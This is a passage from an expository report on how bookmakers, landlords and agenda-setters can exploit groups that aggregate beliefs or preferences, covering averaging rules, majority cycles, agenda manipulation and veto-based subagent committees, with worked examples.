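The observer never loses, and he makes money unless Ruth and Tom both go to the market. Suppose Ruth goes to the fair and Tom to the market. Tom has chosen well, and Ruth's choice would make sense if she expected Tom at the fair. But everyone could tell from his side bet that he had no reason to go there, and the observer profits because she ignored this. The observer doesn't need to know what she believed. The stakes could be pennies, so the side bets need not affect where anyone goes.

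Nau and McCardle proved that an observer can find a risk-free combination of bets that pays him if a particular outcome occurs if and only if that outcome has no chance of occurring in any *correlated equilibrium*. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if a mediator had picked an action for each of them at random, perhaps linking the choices, and told each player only her own. Each player does best by following her instruction if the others follow theirs. Traffic lights work this way, and an observer can't make money from drivers who obey them. Nau and McCardle call an outcome *jointly coherent* if the observer can't profit from it in this way. The proof again depends on separating convex sets.

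Public acceptance of the bets replaces game theorists' usual assumption that the players' payoffs are common knowledge. The result requires players who value each dollar equally and are willing to reveal which bets they would accept. Players can have good reasons to withhold that information, as the example of the odds-setter who overcharges her customer shows.

In 1992, Nau extended the result to games in which players have private information. The players also accept bets that reveal their credences about what the others have learned. The observer can profit unless the players' credences fit a common prior and their actions fit a correlated equilibrium based on it. The observer doesn't need to see anyone's private information, because the bets specify how much each player will win or lose for each thing the players might have learned.

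## Groups that bet or choose by an aggregation rule

The couple who disagreed about rain lost money because each of them could bet the couple's money separately. They could have prevented this by agreeing on one price for each bet and trading only at that price. To do so, a group needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns several credences or rankings into one. The simplest rule for credences is to take the average. An average of coherent credences is coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book from the prices the group posts at one time. But a bookmaker may still profit from how the average changes when the members learn something.

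### Betting at the average

Suppose Ann and Ben run a betting fund. (The example is this report's own.) Let E be the proposition that it will rain this morning, and A the proposition that this afternoon's match won't go ahead. Ann thinks rain is likely but doubts it would stop the match. Ben doesn't expect rain but is certain it would stop the match.

| | Ann | Ben | Fund's average |
|---|---|---|---|
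| Credence in E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Credence that E and A are both true | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Credence in A after learning E | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Before anyone knows whether it will rain, the fund's price for a conditional bet on A given E is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If it rains, Ann and Ben both conditionalize, and the fund's price for a bet on A is 0.75. The prices differ because Ann supplies four-fifths of the fund's credence in E, so the conditional price mostly reflects her opinion, while the price after the rain gives them equal weight.

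The bookmaker can use the Lewis–Teller book. He buys the conditional bet from the fund for $60 and sells the fund a $7.50 side bet that pays $15 if it rains. If it rains, he also sells the fund an ordinary $100 bet on A for $75.

| What happens | Side bet on rain, bought for $7.50 | Conditional bet on A, sold for $60 | Later bet on A, bought for $75 | Fund's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rain | −$7.50 | void | no offer | −$7.50 |
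| Rain, no match | +$7.50 | −$40 | +$25 | −$7.50 |
| Rain, match goes ahead | +$7.50 | +$60 | −$75 | −$7.50 |

Neither Ann nor Ben could lose money this way when betting alone, because each of them updates by Conditionalization.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, describe a company board with the same problem. Half the board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance. The other half reverses these chances, and everyone thinks the two results are independent. A stockbroker sells the board, for $20,000, a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives this a 5/9 chance, so they all approve. Once the anvil factory has succeeded or failed, she charges $18,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if the balloon factory does the same. The average credence in this is 1/2, so by its rule the board buys. It has then paid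 $38,000 and will get back $37,000.

The stockbroker has an offer ready for either result, so she doesn't need a side bet. Even if she told the board her whole plan at the start, its rule would still commit it to both bets. The board could escape only by setting the rule aside and judging the bets together.

### What the bookmaker must know about the weights

A group may give some members more weight than others. If Ann has weight *w* and Ben has 1 − *w*, the fund's credence in E is 0.2 + 0.6*w* and its credence in E and A together is 0.2 + 0.2*w*. After rain, its price for A is 1 − 0.5*w*. The price therefore rises above the earlier conditional price by

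(1 − 0.5*w*) − (0.2 + 0.2*w*)/(0.2 + 0.6*w*) = 0.3*w*(1 − *w*)/(0.2 + 0.6*w*).

| Ann's weight | Fund's price for E | Conditional price for A | Price for A after rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.846 | 0.95 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.75 | 0.150 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.514 | 0.55 | 0.036 |

The gap is positive unless one member has all the weight. So a bookmaker who doesn't know the weights still knows to buy the conditional bet in the morning. To guarantee a profit, he also needs to know a minimum for the gap. If he knows that each member has at least a tenth of the weight, he can count on a gap of at least about 0.036.

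If he knows Ann's and Ben's credences, he can often work out *w* from the fund's price for rain. For example, a price of 0.35 means that Ann's weight is 1/4.

With two members, the direction of the gap depends only on how they disagree. The fund's price for A will rise if the member who is more confident of E is less confident of A given E, and fall if the same member is more confident of both. A bookmaker who knows only that the fund averages its members' probabilities can't tell which side of the bet to take.

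### Changing the weights

The bookmaker also has to know that the weights will stay the same. Suppose that after each piece of news, the fund multiplies each member's weight by the credence she gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If Ann and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, Ann's weight becomes 0.8 and Ben's becomes 0.2. The fund's price for A is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as its conditional price in the morning.

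A bookmaker who expected a price of 0.75 has bought the conditional bet for $60 and can resell it for only $60. He is left with the side bet, on which he loses $7.50 if it rains and makes $7.50 if it doesn't. He has no sure gain, and at the fund's odds his expected gain is zero.

With this rule, the fund behaves like a single agent who starts with Ann and Ben's average credences and conditionalizes, so by Skyrms's theorem it is protected from Dutch books. But the fund has to remember what each member said about past events, because their present credences alone no longer determine its price. The rule may also reward the wrong skill. Ann gains influence over the price of a bet on the match because she was right about the rain, although Ben may know much more about how the groundskeepers deal with wet grass.

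### Geometric averaging

A group that doesn't want to keep records can use *geometric averaging*. For each complete description of how things might turn out, the group raises each member's credence to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1. If there are two members with equal weights, the group takes the square root of the product of their credences before rescaling.

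This rule *commutes* with Conditionalization when everyone learns the same thing, which means that the group gets the same prices whether updating comes before or after combining the members' credences. When a member learns E, her credence in every possibility outside E falls to zero, and her credences in the remaining possibilities all grow by the same factor. That factor may differ between members, but it cancels when the group rescales the combined credences, because it is the same for every remaining possibility. The group's prices therefore change as if the group had conditionalized.

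If Ben's credence in A given E were 0.9 instead of 1, the fund's geometric price for A given E would be 0.75 both before and after the rain. With his actual credence of 1, the price is 1 at both times, whatever Ann thinks. A member who gives some possibility a credence of zero therefore fixes the group's price for it at zero. If the members between them rule out every possibility, the rule gives no prices.

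In 1964, Albert Madansky proposed a more general requirement, *external Bayesianity*, which also covers evidence that makes some possibilities more likely without ruling any out. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that geometric averaging meets this requirement if the weights are fixed and add up to 1, a result they credit to Christian Genest among others. The weights can also depend on the members' credences, as long as the weights don't change when everyone updates on the same evidence. In 1986, Genest, Kevin McConway and Mark Schervish described the full range of rules that meet the requirement.

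The company board would be safe from the stockbroker if it used geometric averaging. It would give each of the four combinations of success and failure a credence of 1/4. The first bet would then have only an even chance of winning, so the board would turn it down, even though every member wanted to make it.

Russell and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid. The following example applies the numbers from one of their proofs to a three-horse race.

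| | Arrow | Bramble | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member's credence | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Second member's credence | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

If the group's rule treats its members alike, treats the horses alike, and keeps any credence on which the members agree, it must give Comet 2/7 and the other two horses 5/14 each. If Arrow then falls at the first fence and the group conditionalizes, its credence in Bramble becomes 5/9. But the first member now gives Bramble 2/3 and Comet 1/3, and the second gives Bramble 1/3 and Comet 2/3, so the rule's equal treatment of members and horses requires a credence of 1/2 in Bramble. A bookmaker who knows the rule can exploit the difference between 5/9 and 1/2.

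Geometric averaging avoids this by giving each horse a probability of 1/3 at the start. The group will then pay $33 for a bet that pays $100 if Comet wins, although both members think the bet is worth less than $29. Someone who knows the rule and the members' credences can sell them that bet. Both members expect to lose money on it, though the seller isn't certain to profit because Comet may win.

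The result of geometric averaging also depends on how finely the group divides the possibilities, so whoever draws up the list of possibilities can influence it. If the group considered only "Comet wins" and "Comet loses", its price for Comet would be 2/7. Similarly, the company board would have accepted the stockbroker's first bet if it had pooled only its members' credences about whether exactly one factory would succeed. Dietrich and List point out that with ordinary averaging, nobody can change the group's credence in snow by adding hail to the list of topics. But someone can influence that credence by choosing whether to release a relevant fact before or after the group combines its opinions.

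### News that only some members hear

In the cases so far, every member learns the same thing. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, also considers news that reaches only one member. If the news is a proposition E to which the group already assigns a credence, geometric averaging still works, provided that every member has positive weight. One member's certainty of E then reduces the group's credence in everything incompatible with E to zero.

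Other kinds of news cause trouble. Suppose the group prices bets on the weather but not on forecasts, and two members each have credence 1/2 in rain. A forecast of rain is twice as likely if it will rain as if it won't, so a member who hears it should have credence 2/3. The table's alternative to geometric averaging multiplies the members' credences and rescales the products, without taking a root.

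| Group's credence in rain | One member hears the forecast | Both hear the same forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric averaging, equal weights | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Multiplication | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Geometric averaging gives the forecast too little weight if only one member has heard it, and multiplication counts it twice if both have. Dietrich proves that no aggregation rule based only on the members' present credences gets every case right. To choose between averaging and multiplication, the group has to know whether its members' opinions rest on shared or separate evidence.

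Dietrich argues that a bookmaker can also exploit a group that mishandles private news, since the bookmaker could be someone who has heard the news, even a member of the group. Such a bet would be unfair under the strict form of the equal-information rule suggested by the Story of the Hats, because the other members haven't heard the news. The bookmaker might instead infer the news from a change in the group's published price, but then the other members could too, and the news would no longer be private.

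### Majority votes

A group's rankings can go wrong even if no member learns anything. Suppose Cass joins Ann and Ben, and the three are choosing whether to rent an office together at the harbor, by the station or in the park.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Harbor | Station | Park |
| Ben | Station | Park | Harbor |
| Cass | Park | Harbor | Station |

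None of the three partners has a circular ranking, but two prefer the harbor to the station, two prefer the station to the park, and two prefer the park to the harbor. If the partners decide by majority vote, the group's preferences are circular.

A landlord who owns all three buildings can move the group from the harbor to the park, from the park to the station and from the station back to the harbor, charging $30 each time. Each move wins by two votes to one if the majority cares enough to pay the fee. The landlord needs to know which office would win each vote, but not how each member would vote. If he doesn't know which way the cycle runs, he can find out by making offers and seeing which the group accepts.

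Foresight doesn't protect them from the Upfront Money Pump. The landlord first asks for $20 to let them stay at the harbor. If they refuse, he will offer them the station, and if they refuse that too, the park. On the last offer, Ben and Cass would outvote Ann and choose the park. Knowing this, Ann and Ben would vote for the station when he offered it. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to the station, and Ann and Cass vote to pay because they prefer the harbor, even with $20 less.

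The group pays only because its members can predict one another's votes. If Ann and Cass both wrongly believed that Ben preferred the harbor to the park, they would expect to keep the harbor for free by refusing every offer, so they would vote against paying.

### Several criteria in one mind

A single person can have the same problem if she compares options by several criteria. Rabinowicz describes three ways this can happen. In one, she prefers whichever option wins on most criteria, as if each criterion were a vote.

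She can avoid counting votes by preferring one option to another when it is better on some criterion and worse on none. This *Pareto* rule seems hard to object to, but the shopper with the Christmas ornaments follows it and still has circular preferences, because she can't see small differences in color.

The third way is to rank the criteria, so that a less important one matters only when the more important ones are tied (*lexical* priority). In Rabinowicz's example, people save time by walking across a lawn, but the lawn's beauty ranks above saving time. One more crossing never makes a visible difference to the grass, so the time saved always decides in favor of crossing. After enough crossings, the damage is visible, and everyone would rather have the untouched lawn back. The example works even if beauty doesn't always come first, as long as the time saved by all the crossings together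 can't make up for a ruined lawn.

A group might follow the Pareto rule, agreeing to every change that some member favors and nobody opposes. If the members can't notice small differences, an exploiter who knows which differences they miss can lead them through a series of changes back to where they started, with nobody voting against him.

### Choosing the order of the votes

The partners could stop the landlord by making their earlier votes binding. If they have voted to rank the harbor above the station and the station above the park, they rank the harbor above the park without another vote. This prevents a circular ranking, but gives some power to whoever sets the order of the votes.

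Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, study a committee that ranks its options this way, with a non-voting chair who chooses which pair comes next. Suppose the partners have a chair who likes the harbor best and the park least. She should first have them vote between the station and the park, her two least favorite offices. The station wins. She then puts the station against the harbor, and the harbor wins. The final ranking is the same as her own, with the harbor above the park even though two of the three partners prefer the park to the harbor. If she had started with the harbor against the park, the harbor would have lost and might have finished last.

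The chair doesn't have to know how anyone will vote. With more options, she puts the winner of the first vote against her third-least favorite, the winner of that against her fourth-least favorite, and so on until she has an overall winner. Then she repeats the process with the remaining options, skipping any pair that earlier votes have settled. Curello and Sinander prove that, however the votes go, she ends up with a ranking that she couldn't have improved by knowing them all in advance. One ranking improves on another if it agrees with her own ranking on every pair where the other does, and on at least one more. Sometimes several rankings are unimprovable, so she may not get her favorite among them.

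Other strategies work equally well if they avoid two mistakes. Suppose the chair prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, and the committee has already ranked *y* above *z*. She shouldn't ask for a vote between *x* and *z*, because if *x* beat *y*, *x* would go above *z* without a vote. Suppose instead that she prefers *x* to both *y* and *z*, but the committee has ranked *z* above *y*. She shouldn't ask for a vote between *x* and *y*, because if *x* lost, *x* would go below *z* as well.

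She does need to know the committee's procedure, and the result of a vote on any pair must not depend on the committee's earlier decisions. Strategic voting might break this condition. Curello and Sinander reply that voting insincerely gives a member no clear advantage and can leave that member with a clearly worse ranking. They add that the same analysis applies to an adviser who asks a leader with circular preferences to compare options two at a time.

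In most earlier work, the question was which single option an agenda-setter could get a committee to choose. According to Curello and Sinander, Nicholas Miller in 1977 and Jeffrey Banks in 1985 answered this for an agenda-setter who knows the voters' preferences. For many years, the only paper on an agenda-setter who doesn't know them was by Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Palfrey.

### Committees with vetoes

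A committee can avoid circular preferences by requiring everyone's consent to any change. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) uses such committees to model agents with incomplete preferences. For example, someone might keep a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni, and keep a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom. She behaves like a committee of two in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and each has a veto.

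Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. Each member gives every option a score, and the committee prefers one option to another exactly when every member scores it higher. The smallest number of members needed is the *order dimension* of the preferences. It is two for the pizzas, but can be much larger.

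Nobody can money-pump such a committee if all its members dislike losing money. Any member can veto a change, so the committee never agrees to a series of trades that takes it back to where it started with less money. But the vetoes can also make the committee miss opportunities. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, revises the earlier argument for this reason. Its example is two friends, John and David, who have to share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

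| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Value to David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell propose a lottery in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both friends prefer.

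Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they have mushroom, there is a 40% chance that someone will offer them anchovy, and if they have anchovy, there is an 80% chance that someone will offer them pepperoni. They get no other offers. John is certain to give up his veto, and there is a 50% chance that David will give up his.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected value | David's expected value |
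|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| With the contract | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, unless bargaining breaks down, members will keep making such contracts until the committee acts as if it were maximizing a single utility function.

### What the members must know

Neither John nor David needs to know how strongly the other feels about the toppings. Since the chance of anchovy stays the same, they only need to know that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But they have to agree about the offers to come. If John thought there was only a 10% chance of being offered pepperoni in exchange for anchovy, the contract would look bad to him even if David gave up his veto completely, because he would expect to lose 0.2 from the extra anchovy and gain only 0.1 from the extra pepperoni.

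Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they assume shared beliefs, and suggest that members who disagree might add bets or insurance to the contract. That could work, but an outsider can also take a sure profit from a group whose members would bet with one another because they have no common prior.

The members must also be able to rely on each other. When someone offers anchovy in exchange for the mushroom pizza, John will want his veto back. David has to know that John can't reclaim it, and both have to be able to check the result of the lottery.

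The argument applies less well to a single person whose preferences have gaps. David stops the change from anchovy to pepperoni because he dislikes it. The owner of the Fabergé egg doesn't dislike exchanging it for the album, so she can accept if she sees something better coming. She needs a contract only if she treats every gap as a reason to keep what she has. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit this is odd, though it might fit an agent whose designer plans ahead for it.

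### What an outsider can infer

An outside observer may misread a committee's preferences. After the lottery, John and David might always accept anchovy in place of mushroom. An observer who didn't know about the contract would conclude that neither minded the change.

An observer can also wrongly conclude that someone's preferences are circular. In an example from *Why Subagents?*, a traveler prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. An exploiter who has seen her pay to exchange Boston for New York on one trip and New York for Boston on another might expect her to pay for both exchanges on the same trip. But if she has come from Washington, she pays him once to go to New York and then refuses to go back to Boston. Her starting point is a *hidden state*, something that affects her choices but doesn't appear in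 his records.

Wentworth applies the same idea to markets, whose choices can depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* objects that this distribution is a hidden state only to an observer who records total quantities and not what each trader holds. A market can reasonably respond differently when Alice gains 25,000 peppers and loses 10,000 mushrooms than when Bob does, even though the totals change by the same amount.

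The betting fund that changes its members' weights also has a hidden state. Even if a bookmaker knows the fund's rule and what Ann and Ben now think about the match, he can't work out its price for A unless he knows what they said about the rain.
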